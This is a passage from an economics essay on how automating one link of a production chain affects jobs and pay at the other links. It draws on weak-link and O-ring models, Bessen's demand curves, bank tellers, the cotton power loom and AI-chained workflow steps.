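| an eighth | 8% | 19% | 40% | 84% |

When σ is below one, a link that keeps improving becomes a small link, and its workers end up in the same weak position as those in the 10-worker link. Suppose demand is very elastic, with ε at 4, and the links work in fixed proportions. The first doubling of productivity raises the number of translators from 40 to 49, the second lowers it to 42 and the third to 28. Translators who did well out of the first version of the software could easily expect the next one to help them too, when it would reduce their numbers.

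The weak-link view applies the same arithmetic to a whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) model production as a large set of tasks that all have to be done, by people or by machines, with σ below one. If machines performed every task but one in unlimited quantities, the remaining task would still limit output. Income moves towards the tasks that stay slow, because they are scarce. Jones and Tonetti support this with the share of American business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and then fell to 3.0 per cent, although computing power had grown enormously. The earlier rise also fits their model, provided that computers were then taking over new tasks as well as improving at old ones.

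They also work out the effect of making a group of tasks free and unlimited. If the tasks have a share s of the economy, output grows by the factor

(1/(1 − s)) to the power σ/(1 − σ)

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. With σ at ½ the exponent is one, so unlimited free software raises output by about 2 per cent. The gain matches software's share of the economy only at this value of σ, though Jones has presented the match to lay audiences as a general rule for anything in unlimited supply. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is less than 1 per cent, and at ¾ it is 6 per cent. The gain grows without limit as σ approaches one, because no task is then indispensable.

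These gains are small compared with the guidebook publisher's. At an elasticity of 1.5, the publisher more than doubled its output when translation became free. It could do so because it hired 69 more people for its other links from the rest of the economy. The economy as a whole can't expand this way because its number of workers is fixed.

Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does half of all labour, worth a third of the economy, in unlimited quantities and at no cost. With σ at 0.3, output rises by only 18 per cent. The calculation holds everything else constant, including the labour and machines at work on the remaining tasks, so the displaced workers produce nothing. If all of them moved into the remaining tasks and were worth as much there as before, the same formula would allow a gain of up to nearly 80 per cent. The gain therefore depends heavily on whether displaced workers can move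 to other tasks.

Income that moves to a slow link may not reach the workers there. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a commentary on Jones's essay, points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources. If the bottleneck is a building plot or a licence, its owner collects the gain.

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models how one weak task lowers the value of a whole product. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Kremer defines a task's quality as the fraction of the product's full value that survives the task, and multiplies the qualities together. A product with ten tasks, each at 95 per cent, keeps about 60 per cent of its value, and perfecting one task raises that only to 63 per cent. A firm cannot make up for low quality with quantity,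 for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

Kremer's limit comes from mistakes at the other tasks, while Jones and Tonetti's comes from a shortage of those tasks' output. The effect on neighbouring workers is similar. A careful editor is worth more to a publisher whose translations are already good, because a careless one would spoil a better book. Kremer concluded that firms with skilled workers at most tasks will pay the most for a skilled worker at the remaining one. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb have since adapted the model to how one person divides time among tasks.

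### How low σ is in practice

Jones and Tonetti choose 0.3 for σ between tasks partly because of studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. One survey of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, and two recent papers estimate 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.5. These estimates are upper limits on σ between tasks, because firms can also hand whole tasks over to machines, which makes workers and machines look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

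Whether σ is 0.3 or 0.7 changes the outcome for some workers. In a link that accounts for 40 per cent of the cost, with ε at 1.5, employment falls by 0.22 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in productivity if σ is 0.3, and stays roughly level if σ is 0.7. In a link that accounts for 10 per cent of the cost, employment falls at either value. A prediction of job losses is therefore much more reliable for a small link than for a large one.

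Estimates of σ for the whole economy may also be a poor guide to a particular chain. Gosselin (2026) finds that American industries differ meaningfully in how easily they replace one purchased input with another, and that a single estimate for all of them is too low for the median industry. Even within one activity, the estimate can depend on how researchers define the inputs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ between the staff and the computing power of AI companies. When the second input is all research computing, σ is about 2.6, which makes the two easy substitutes, but when it is experiments close to the size of the leading models, σ is indistinguishable from zero.

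The clearest case of fixed proportions comes from the 2011 Tohoku earthquake, which interrupted supplies from Japan to the American affiliates of Japanese companies. According to *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, the affiliates' output fell roughly one for one with their imports in the following months. But the affiliates had little time in those months to find other suppliers or redesign their products.

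Substitution becomes easier over time. The economist Seth Benzell gives the example of space flight in Empiricrafting's *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode about Kremer's paper. The shuttle depended on its O-rings, but there are now several ways to reach orbit, each with its own weak point. Benzell and his co-host Andrey Fradkin think that tasks complement one another most strongly within one person, less so within a firm, and least across a whole economy. If they are right, gains for workers at neighbouring links should be largest soon after the automation and shrink as producers learn to do without them.

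Inventors also have a reason to work on whatever has become the bottleneck. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that new ideas in the Jones and Tonetti model improve machines at all tasks together, even though the rewards are greatest at the tasks that hold back the rest. Hicks argued much the same in 1932, writing that a change in relative prices encourages inventions that use less of the input that has become expensive. Higher income at a slow link therefore benefits its workers but also gives inventors more reason to automate their work.

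### Whether there is anyone to gain

The model predicts that the rest of the chain gains, but this depends on its assumptions about prices and wages. If the publisher has no competitors and keeps the price at 100, it sells no extra books. Doubling the translators' productivity then leaves 20 translators and the same 60 other workers, and the publisher keeps the saving as profit.

Wages may also change. Suppose editors and designers are so scarce that the publisher cannot hire any more. It cannot produce more books, so the price stays at 100, of which translation takes 20. If employers compete for the scarce workers, the other 80 goes to the 60 people at the other links, whose pay rises by a third. Only 20 translators remain, however elastic the demand for guidebooks is. Marshall's general rule was that demand for an input responds more to its price when it is easy to get more of the inputs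 used with it. Workers at an automated link therefore benefit if the neighbouring links are easy to enter, at the expense of the workers already there. The cotton weavers' golden age ended partly because their trade was so easy to enter.

The other links must also still employ people. The formula s(ε − σ)g gives a percentage change, so the number of jobs gained or lost depends on how many people those links employ to begin with. Suppose that in the 100-worker example the other links employed 10 people instead of 60, and machines accounted for the rest of the cost. With ε at 1.5 and translators twice as productive, jobs at the other links would rise from 10 to 14, while translators' jobs would fall from 40 to 28. Employment in the chain would drop from 50 to 42, even though demand is elastic and sales rise by 40 per cent.

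The cotton industry was in this position when the power loom spread. Cheap spinning had earlier created work in weaving, which was then done by hand. Cheaper weaving sold more cloth and so raised demand for yarn, but mills were already spinning by machine and needed little extra labour to make more. Most of the benefit went to mill owners and to people who bought cloth.

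## How far demand grows when the finished product gets cheaper

In the guidebook example, cheaper translation added 24 jobs at the publisher's other links if the price elasticity of demand, ε, was 1.5, but only 7 if it was 0.5. Those elasticities were illustrative, and real ones change as a product gets cheaper. Economists have measured them over long periods for some factory goods, but hardly ever for the services that AI is making cheaper.

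### Demand for the book and demand for the translation

Whether the rest of a chain hires depends on how strongly demand for the finished product responds to its price. In guidebook publishing, publishers buy the translations and readers buy the books, and the two groups can respond very differently to a price cut. The elasticity of publishers' demand for translation is sε + (1 − s)σ, where s is translation's share of the cost, ε is the elasticity of readers' demand for guidebooks, and σ is how easily publishers can substitute translation for other inputs. Suppose s is 0.1, σ is 0.3 and ε is 4. If translation gets 1 per cent cheaper, publishers buy only 0.67 per cent more of it. Anyone who looked only at publishers' purchases would think demand was weak, even though readers are buying more books and editors and designers have more work.

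Some customers buy a single link directly. For someone who needs a birth certificate translated for a visa, the translation is the whole product, so s is one and the two elasticities are the same. That customer needs only one translation, however cheap it gets.

### Cotton, steel and cars

In 1958 American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers, and steelmakers employed more than 500,000. By 2011 the mills employed 16,000 and the steelmakers 100,000. Machines had been raising productivity in both industries since the nineteenth century, yet employment grew for most of that time. In *Technology and Jobs in the Long Run*, Bessen examines why the same kind of progress first added jobs and later removed them. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cloth rose a hundredfold, so making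 it took more than three times as much work.

His explanation starts from an observation the French engineer Jules Dupuit made in 1844. When stone gets cheaper, people who already use it pay less, and others start using it in place of brick or to pave roads. Similarly, people will pay a lot for their first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. While the price is high, most possible uses are still too expensive, so a price cut adds many of them. Once people have met most of their needs, further cuts add little demand.

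The table shows how this works for a hypothetical product that 1,000 people might each buy once. The most each person would pay varies, with a median of 10 and about two thirds of people between 4 and 27. Wages are the only cost, each worker earns 100, and output per worker doubles from one row to the next.

| Price | Output per worker | Buyers | ε at this price | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
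| 80 | 1.25 | 19 | 2.4 | 15 |
| 40 | 2.5 | 83 | 1.8 | 33 |
| 20 | 5 | 244 | 1.3 | 49 |
| 10 | 10 | 500 | 0.8 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 756 | 0.4 | 38 |
| 2.50 | 40 | 917 | 0.2 | 23 |
| 1.25 | 80 | 981 | 0.05 | 12 |

Employment peaks at a price of about 13.5, where ε passes one. Nothing about the technology changes at that point.

Bessen fitted a curve of this shape to American data going back as far as 1810. He measured output in yards of cloth, tons of steel and numbers of vehicles, added net imports and divided by the population to get consumption per person. His only explanatory variable was labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked. Productivity can stand in for price because, if competition keeps prices close to labour costs, a product gets cheaper relative to wages as workers produce more per hour. Productivity and price did move closely together in cotton and steel, but he had no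 suitable price series for cars. He ended the cotton data in 1995 and the steel data in 1982 because after that Americans bought too much of both in imported clothes and machinery, which his consumption figures miss.

In the fitted curves, ε fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Bessen treats a whole industry as one link, so s is one, and employment changes by ε − 1 per cent for each 1 per cent gain in productivity. Such a gain would have raised cotton employment by 1.13 per cent in 1810 and cut it by 0.98 per cent in 1995.

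The early elasticities were also high enough to protect workers at some single links. If the links are used in fixed proportions, workers at an automated link keep all their jobs when ε is at least 1/s, where s is the link's share of cost. To qualify, a link would have needed at least 15 per cent of the cost for cars in 1910 and 47 per cent for cotton in 1810. Once ε is below one, no link qualifies. By the end of Bessen's data, ε in all three industries was also below 0.3, the value of σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer. When ε is below σ, even workers at the other links lose when one link gets cheaper.

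These estimates need some care. They measure price relative to wages, which rose over the same two centuries, so the elasticities combine the effect of cheaper cloth with that of richer customers. The three industries are also famous because they grew so much, so they may not be typical. ThePrint's *Why AI hasn’t triggered the predicted white-collar layoffs* (2026) points out that in farming, machines raised yields enormously but employment shrank, because people's appetite for food did not grow to match. Finally, Bessen's early consumption figures include cloth that American households made for themselves, but his employment figures count only wage earners. They therefore leave out the work that families lost when factory cloth replaced their own, much as accounts of the cotton boom leave out Britain's hand spinners.

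A growing industry can therefore still ruin some of the people in its chain. In *Automation and Jobs*, the published version of the study, Bessen (2019) concluded that automation might not cause mass unemployment but may well force workers into new industries and occupations.

### Jobs in neighbouring industries

The links of a chain often belong to different industries, and cheaper work in one may create jobs in another. Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?*, measured this for 28 industries in 19 rich countries from 1970 to 2007. They measured technical progress by total factor productivity, the growth in output that additional labour and machinery cannot explain. An industry's employment is used to calculate its productivity, which could create a false link between the two, so Autor and Salomons used the average productivity growth of the same industry in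 the other countries. They then traced the effects on customers and suppliers over the next five years using input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

| Where the jobs changed | Effect on total employment, per year |
|---|---|
| in the industry that became more productive | −0.22% |
| in industries that buy from it | +0.35% |
| in industries that sell to it | +0.05% |
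| across the economy, through higher incomes | +0.30% |
| net effect | +0.48% |

Over the 37 years studied, the direct effect of productivity growth reduced employment by about 8 per cent, but the net effect increased it by nearly a fifth. Within the same broad sector, an industry whose productivity grew 1 per cent faster produced about 0.5 per cent more and employed about 0.4 per cent fewer people. The typical industry in these countries was therefore already on the falling side of Bessen's curve.

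When productivity rose in one industry, most of the gain to other industries went to its customers. Autor and Salomons found no statistically clear effect on suppliers, which they attribute to price and quantity effects cancelling out. Mechanisation in British cotton also helped the buyers of yarn more than its suppliers. In Autor and Salomons's study, the customer industries gained workers, but the total wages they paid did not clearly rise. Productivity growth also lowered labour's share of income across the economy, by about 10 per cent over the period.

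These results are only indirect evidence about a single link. One of the 28 industries covers paper, printing and publishing, so if a publisher replaced its own translators with software and hired editors, both changes would fall inside the same figure. If the publisher bought its translations from an outside agency, the new editors would count as a gain in a customer industry. The estimates therefore support the idea that cheaper links help the firms that buy from them, but they provide little evidence about links inside one firm. Total factor productivity also combines automation with every other kind of improvement. The data contain almost no example of knowledge work becoming more productive, and in the category that includes computing, research and other business services, measured productivity fell by about 1.7 per cent a year.

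### Bank tellers and the cash machine

Optimists about AI often cite the bank teller. Cash machines took over part of the teller's job, so each branch needed fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Writing in Fortune (2026), the chief economist of the investment company Vanguard notes that total teller employment in the United States stayed "broadly stable" from 1980 to 2010. A University of Michigan case study reports that the number of tellers rose from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came in the 1970s, before cash machines were common. Cash machines may not have reduced total teller employment, but there is little sign that they increased it.

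For banks, the equivalent of the publisher's finished product was service at a branch. The number of branches grew enough to roughly offset the fall in tellers per branch, so for tellers, demand behaved as if its elasticity were about one. This is a loose reading, because nobody knows how many branches banks would have opened without ATMs.

Teller employment fell after 2010. Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* puts the drop at nearly 30 per cent, which implies fewer than 500,000 tellers in 2010 and conflicts with the Michigan figure. The later numbers agree better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 tellers in the United States in 2025 and projects 294,500 by 2035. Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the collapse to the phone. The Bureau similarly explains that customers who deposit cheques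 by phone have less reason to visit a branch, and that banks are closing branches. Newer machines, including video kiosks that let one teller serve several places, are again cutting the number of tellers per branch, but this time the number of branches is not growing to make up for it.

An elasticity describes how many more people use a bank branch when branches get cheaper. It does not cover a different product that makes the branch unnecessary, as cars did to carriages. According to Bessen's figures, American makers built 538,000 carriages, buggies and sulkies in 1914 and only 34,000 in 1921, and cheaper carriages would hardly have saved them. His demand curves apply only while no close substitute is improving quickly. An author whose readers turn to a chatbot for travel advice would be in the same position as the bank tellers, however elastic the demand for guidebooks had been.

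The tellers' case also suggests that weak demand affects hiring first. Job postings for tellers have fallen by almost two thirds since 2010, much more than employment. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduced hiring also accounted for more of the losses than layoffs when demand elasticity was low, at 1.5. It made up 13 of the 21.6 human jobs lost, and layoffs made up the rest. People looking for a first job may therefore be affected before those who already have one.

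### Knowledge services

Nobody appears to have published an estimate from 2025 or 2026 of how much more legal advice, software, writing or design people buy when its price falls by 1 per cent. Researchers have mostly measured how much faster AI makes workers, which cannot show how much demand will grow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the gains are usually 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. If everyone in a firm became 30 per cent faster and the price fell in proportion, the quantity sold would rise by 30 per cent with ε at 1, and nobody would need to leave. With ε at 0.5, it would rise by 14 per cent, and the firm would need only 88 of every 100 workers.

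The closest recent estimate is of demand for AI itself. Anthropic (2025) compared the tasks that customers' software sent to its Claude models and found that, among otherwise similar tasks, customers used AI 0.29 per cent less for each 1 per cent increase in cost. Anthropic calls this a preliminary exploration, and it compares different tasks, not the same task before and after a price cut. AI is also an input to what those customers sell, and probably a small part of the cost. For a small input, the weighted average of ε and σ is almost entirely σ, so the estimate probably reflects how easily firms swap AI for other inputs. It doesn't show that people would want little more software or legal advice if these got cheaper.

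The evidence on legal services is better but still does not show how demand responds to price. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the number of people representing themselves in American federal civil cases was stable for a long time and then rose sharply, especially in several kinds of case where drafting the opening document matters. Households' real spending on legal services also stayed strong. These facts could mean that cheaper drafting has brought in people who would not otherwise have sued, opening up new uses for the courts as cheap cloth did for cotton and creating more work for judges, clerks and opposing lawyers. They could also mean that software has replaced lawyers these people would have hired. The paper does not identify how much of the change is due to AI.

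The price elasticity of demand for legal work is hard to estimate because average billing rates don't track the price of the same service over time. If clients start doing the routine work themselves and take only difficult questions to a lawyer, the average hourly rate rises even though no service has become more expensive. Similar gaps in data have led Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, to call for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time, according to the magazine The Argument.

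Without estimates, the best guide is Bessen's question of how many needs the current price leaves unmet. Bessen applies his argument about demand to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, but he does not claim to know the answer for services. Many people probably have legal problems but cannot afford a lawyer, so demand for basic advice may be elastic. Households would still file one tax return a year if accountants became cheaper. Most readers are limited more by the ten hours a novel takes to read than by its price, so making novels free would increase demand only somewhat. These are guesses about where each product lies on the demand curve, and a jobs forecast based on them is no more reliable.

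Even elastic demand creates no jobs if the price stays high, and AI suppliers as well as publishers could keep it high. According to ThePrint's article, AI suppliers now compete hard, and by some estimates the cost of a given level of capability falls tenfold a year. But if a few suppliers came to dominate, they could base their prices on the wages their product saves. The publisher would then pay almost as much for software as it had paid its translators, and guidebooks would cost about the same.

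### Whether lost wages shrink demand

If displaced workers lose pay and nothing replaces it, they buy less, and the demand that was supposed to create jobs at the other links may shrink. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model why firms that foresee this would still automate.

In one of their examples, a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so a firm saves 70 by automating. The displaced worker recovers 30 from a new job or benefits and so loses 70 in income. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 in sales. If it has seven equal firms, the one that automated bears 5 of that loss and its rivals bear the other 30. The firm therefore gains 65, minus the cost of fitting AI into its work, which rises with each further task it automates. Firms acting together would stop automating when that cost reached 35 per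 task, but each firm acting alone continues until it reaches 65. All seven end up with lower profits than if they had stopped at 35, and the workers are worse off too.

The effect grows with the number of competitors and disappears for a monopolist, who bears the whole loss. It also disappears if displaced workers recover all their lost income. If they move into better-paid jobs, the effect reverses and firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this last case is unlikely, because displaced workers in past episodes had large and lasting earnings losses.

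When AI automates one link in one chain, the workers' lost income does little to reduce demand for the finished product. Few translators spend much of their income on guidebooks, for example, so when they earn less, it is mostly grocers and landlords who lose their spending. The effect on demand matters if many chains automate at once.

Even then, the effect on total demand depends largely on who receives the savings. In the basic model, each industry's output is fixed and the price adjusts only so that customers buy all of it, so cheaper production does not itself lower the price. The owners keep the savings and spend none of them on the industry's products, though the authors report that firms still automate too much when they relax this assumption. In the guidebook chain, competition passes the savings to readers instead. With ε at 0.5, total wages fall from 100 to 89, but readers also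 spend 11 less on guidebooks and can spend that money elsewhere. Total demand shrinks only if the money goes to people who spend less of it than the displaced workers did. The objection is therefore strongest where firm owners or AI suppliers keep most of the gain.

Autor and Salomons found that higher incomes from productivity growth added about 0.3 per cent a year to employment, even though labour's share of income was falling. But total employment grew in all 19 countries over the period they studied, so their estimates cannot show what would happen if AI displaced people faster than other work appeared.

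## Whether automation stops at one link

Cheap translation created work for editors and designers in the guidebook chain because software could not do their jobs. Hopeful accounts of bottlenecks usually assume that software cannot do the remaining work. In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, income moves towards the tasks that stay slow, but this helps workers only while people do those tasks. In cotton, spinning machines made weavers prosperous, but the first usable power loom arrived about thirty years later.

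When automating one link raises pay at a neighbouring link, automating that link can become worthwhile too. In the earlier example, editors and designers were scarce, and cheap translation raised their pay by a third. Suppose editing software costs a fifth more than editors used to earn. No publisher would have bought it before the pay rise, but now it is a tenth cheaper than an editor. Automation can also spread to a link where pay is ordinary, because software that already does one step may be able to do the next one too, and a person can then check both steps at once.

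### How weavers' pay made the power loom profitable

The idea of a power loom came before the handweavers' best years. Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman who knew nothing about machinery, built one after a holiday in 1784 and spent about £30,000 on it without ever making a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport began working on the problem in 1795, and his loom of 1803 was the first to succeed commercially, although it ran at only 35 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute, about half the speed of a good handweaver. Allen set out to explain why such a slow machine was worth installing.

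He modelled a mill with 100 looms and a ten-horsepower steam engine, at a total cost of £4,531. Most of the costs came from a doctoral thesis by John Lyons, who had reconstructed them from firms' accounts and industry manuals. The return on the mill, r, is the rate at which ten years of discounted profits add up to what the mill cost:

cost of the mill = sum, for t = 1 to 10, of (price of a piece × pieces sold in a year − yearly costs) / (1 + r)^t

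Factory owners expected 10 to 15 per cent. For a return of 15 per cent, this mill had to make about £900 a year.

Weavers' pay affects the result through the price of cloth. The mill sold its cloth for the same price as handwoven cloth, which averaged 279 pence a piece between 1800 and 1814. Allen calculated that the price would have been 249 pence if handweavers had earned only as much as building labourers. The mill wove about 10,000 pieces a year at 38 picks a minute, with the looms running about 13 hours a day, six days a week. At that output, the 30 pence difference comes to about £1,250 a year, more than the profit the owner needed.

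A faster loom could make up the loss, because a factory weaver earned the same weekly wage however much cloth the looms produced. With cloth at 279 pence, a loom had to reach about 38 picks a minute to return 15 per cent, or 36 to return 10 per cent. At 249 pence it had to reach about 64. Allen writes that no loom reached that speed until 1822, although he also puts the best looms at about 65 by 1820. Whichever date is right, the weavers' boom brought the power loom into use nearly twenty years early.

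Allen treats the closeness of 38 picks to Horrocks's actual 35 as evidence for the model. The match is encouraging, but the result is very sensitive to small errors. At 30 picks the return would have been minus 11 per cent, and Allen projected many of the costs back from figures dating from 1815 or later.

Allen also suggests that without the boom the power loom might never have been invented, since nobody would have paid for the extra years of development. This is harder to accept, because Cartwright was still spending heavily on his loom in the late 1780s, when weavers, on Allen's own figures, earned about as much as labourers. Cartwright failed, but high wages were evidently not the only reason to try to develop a power loom.

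Allen's main comparison is with linen in Ulster. A cotton power loom needed only small changes to weave linen, yet Ulster's linen weavers still worked by hand in the 1840s, when few cotton handweavers were left in Britain. Ulster manufacturers knew about the power loom and could easily have bought it, but a handweaver cost them only about a shilling a day. The Famine then cut the population, wages rose in the 1850s, and manufacturers began to install power looms for the coarser cloths.

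The comparison supports Allen, though it doesn't isolate the effect of wages. Linen yarn stretches less than cotton, so the linen loom needed an extra roller and a sturdier frame. Looms also sped up, from about 130 picks a minute in 1842 to 200 by 1860. Some Ulster manufacturers might have bought them in the 1850s even if wages had stayed at a shilling.

Allen makes the same argument about spinning, and most of the dispute over his thesis concerns that work. Humphries and Schneider (2020) enlarged their collection of hand spinners' wages and again found no support for his claim that spinners were well paid. The Economic History Society's *Spinning little stories* describes the work of the historian Styles, who finds that high wages played no part in the invention of the spinning jenny. Styles traces Richard Arkwright's water-frame to a long effort to solve problems of quality and supply in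 luxury textiles. Humphries, in a critique that DeLong (2018) excerpts, argues that inventors were responding to cheap women's and children's labour.

These objections are weaker for weaving, where wage records and cloth prices show high pay in the boom years. Allen counts the power loom as further support for his thesis. Humphries's point also fits Allen's model of the mill, which hired mostly women, at about 11 shillings (132 pence) a week in 1818. The power loom was profitable because it replaced highly paid handweavers with low-paid women.

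Falling pay weakens the incentive to automate. Displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, wages drop, and the next machine saves less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas take this feedback from earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo. In cotton, handweavers' pay collapsed after 1806, mostly for reasons other than displacement, which made Horrocks's loom a steadily worse investment. Mills bought power looms in large numbers only in the 1820s, when the machines were about twice as fast as his. But the feedback protects workers poorly, because those who keep their jobs may end up earning little more than a machine would cost.

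### Rents and the choice of what to automate

A rent is pay above what a worker could earn in the next best job. It may come from a union contract, a licence, bargaining, or an employer who pays more to get better effort. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue that rents make firms more likely to automate the jobs that pay them.

Suppose two workers could each earn 100 elsewhere, and a machine could do either one's task for 120. One earns 100 and the other, thanks to a union contract, earns 135. The firm keeps the first worker and replaces the second, which saves it 15. The second worker takes another job at 100 and loses 35. Together, the firm and the worker are 20 worse off, because the firm spends 120 on a machine to free a worker whose work elsewhere is worth only 100.

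Acemoglu and Restrepo exclude pay for scarce skill from their definition of rents, whereas Allen uses the word for that pay. The firm compares the cost of the machine with the wage in either case, but the distinction matters for everyone else. If weavers earn 135 because there are too few of them, a machine relieves a shortage, and weavers who leave can do work that customers value almost as much. If they earn 135 because of a contract, automation may only move them to jobs where they produce less.

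To test the argument, Acemoglu and Restrepo used American data from 1980 to 2016 on about 500 groups of workers, defined by education, age, sex and ethnic background. If automation is aimed at rents, meaning pay above what workers could earn elsewhere, the better-paid members of an exposed group should lose the most, apart from the few at the very top whose jobs machines cannot do. The largest losses did fall between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. They also measured rents directly, using pay gaps between similar workers in different industries, workers' losses after layoffs, and quit rates, since people rarely leave jobs that pay a rent. On average, automation moved workers out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than they could earn elsewhere.

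By their estimate, automation explains 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and lost rents account for 10 of those 52 points. Dizikes (2026), writing for MIT News, attributes about a fifth of the whole rise in income inequality to lost rents, but by the paper's figures the share is closer to a tenth. Automation's cost savings would have raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain.

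These estimates cover industrial machines and software from before generative AI, and cannot show that rents will matter as much in office work. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat each rent as a fixed mark-up on the wage. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025) instead derives rents from what employers cannot observe. In its model, automating one task can make workers either cheaper or more expensive at another. If they become cheaper, the firm has less reason to automate the second task.

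High pay encourages automation of a link only if a machine can nearly do the work. A licence may raise pay but also require a person to do the job. A notary's fee could be a strong reason to automate the work, but software that cannot legally sign the document will not replace the notary.

### Steps that AI takes over together

Automation can spread even when pay is not high. Demirer and colleagues show that the steps on either side of a given step can lead a firm to hand it to AI, even though a person does it better. They define an AI chain as a run of neighbouring steps that AI completes, with a person checking only the last result.

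In the table, a hypothetical publisher prepares a guidebook chapter in three steps. If an AI attempt fails, a person has to prompt the AI again and check the new result. The expected time is therefore the time for one check divided by the chance of success.

| Step | Time for a person | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate | 10 hours | 2 hours | 90% | 2.2 hours |
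| Edit | 3 hours | 2 hours | 50% | 4 hours |
| Lay out | 4 hours | 1 hour | 90% | 1.1 hours |

If the publisher decides step by step, AI translates, a person edits and AI lays out the pages, which takes 2.2 + 3 + 1.1 = 6.3 hours. Alternatively, AI can do all three steps in a row, and a person checks only the finished pages. The chance that all three go right is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 40 per cent, and each attempt takes one hour to prompt and check:

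expected time for the chain = 1 / (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 2.5 hours

The editor loses the work despite being faster than AI at editing. If the publisher kept the editor, it would have to check the translation, pay for the editing, and then check the layout separately. With these numbers, the chain is cheaper than the step-by-step arrangement as long as AI gets the editing right at least one time in five.

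A worker may even lose a step to AI only because it lies between two steps that AI does well. In an example from Demirer and colleagues, AI succeeds at the middle of three steps only 30 per cent of the time, and joining that step to the last one would take longer than leaving it to a person. But the first step takes a person a long time, and AI does it reliably. Having AI do all three steps in a chain takes 15.6 units of time, compared with 35.4 if each step goes to whichever does it better, the person or AI.

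The result depends heavily on how long the last check takes. The model assumes that checking the final output takes as long as checking the last step alone, and that the checker notices any failure from an earlier step. That seems doubtful for layout, since a page can look perfect and contain a mistranslated museum address. If checking the finished pages took more than about 2.6 hours, the guidebook chain would be slower than the step-by-step arrangement. Demirer and colleagues say their argument still holds if each step adds a little checking time, but they do not say how much it adds in practice. Steps are most at risk when a person can judge the final result quickly, such as when a computer program either passes or fails its tests.

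Automation can also spread suddenly. In a two-step example, Demirer and colleagues gradually raise the general quality of AI. At first a person does both steps. Then AI takes over the easier one, with a check, and further improvements change little for a long stretch. Past a certain quality, the firm has AI do both steps in a row, and the harder one goes directly from a person to AI with no check of its own. AI then succeeds at the harder step only about four times in ten, so a worker who looked only at how well AI did that step would probably have felt safe.

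### Evidence from occupations and business processes

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on two sets of workflows. The first covers 872 American occupations, with tasks from the O\*NET database. They used an index of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to judge which tasks people already do with AI. O\*NET does not record the order of the tasks, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put the tasks in a sensible order. The second set covers 525 business processes, such as procurement and order management, from a catalogue by the American Productivity & Quality Center. Practitioners recorded the order of the steps in these processes, but the catalogue has no data on AI, so the researchers matched each step to the most similar O\*NET task and gave it that task's labels.

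Steps done with AI tend to be next to each other. The average run of consecutive AI steps was 1.45 in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes, counting an AI step on its own as a run of one. Both averages were higher than when the authors shuffled the steps at random 1,000 times. Still, more than half of the runs were a single step.

A task was also more likely to be done with AI if the one before or after it was. The raw difference was 11 percentage points. It fell to 4 or 5 points in comparisons of tasks of the same type in different occupations, which is still sizeable given that people did only 13 per cent of all O\*NET tasks with AI. Tasks two places away made no difference in these stricter comparisons. The business processes contained too few comparable steps to repeat the test.

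Only the business processes clearly show lower use of AI where exposed steps are scattered. There, the share of steps done with AI was 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower when scattering was one standard deviation higher, with the share of exposed steps held equal. In the occupations, the effect was close to zero and statistically unclear. Demirer and colleagues think the order of the steps matters but that the language model's ordering was too rough to show it. This is plausible, but the business process data have a weakness too, since only 4 per cent of the steps had an AI label after matching to O\*NET.

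The authors checked the generated orderings with ten other prompts and against real event logs, and their results held, though they do not claim to have shown cause and effect. A larger gap, for the question of whether automation spreads, is that they count a step as done with AI whether or not a person checks it. The tests therefore show that AI use clusters, perhaps only because neighbouring tasks resemble each other, but not that firms skip the checks in between. The occupational data also describe tasks within one person's job, so it is still untested whether AI chains run across links that belong to different people or companies, such as a translator and a printer.

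### The dressing machine

In the early 1800s, weaving and the step before it were worth mechanising only together. Before weaving, somebody had to dress the warp, the lengthwise threads on the loom, by coating it with flour paste. On the early power looms the weaver did this while the loom stood idle. In 1803 Thomas Johnson of Stockport patented a machine that dressed the warp before it went on the loom. A factory weaver with an assistant could then run two looms instead of one.

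The table gives the speeds at which the power loom would have become worth installing in Allen's model, with and without the dressing machine.

| Handweavers' pay | With a dressing machine | Without one |
|---|---|---|
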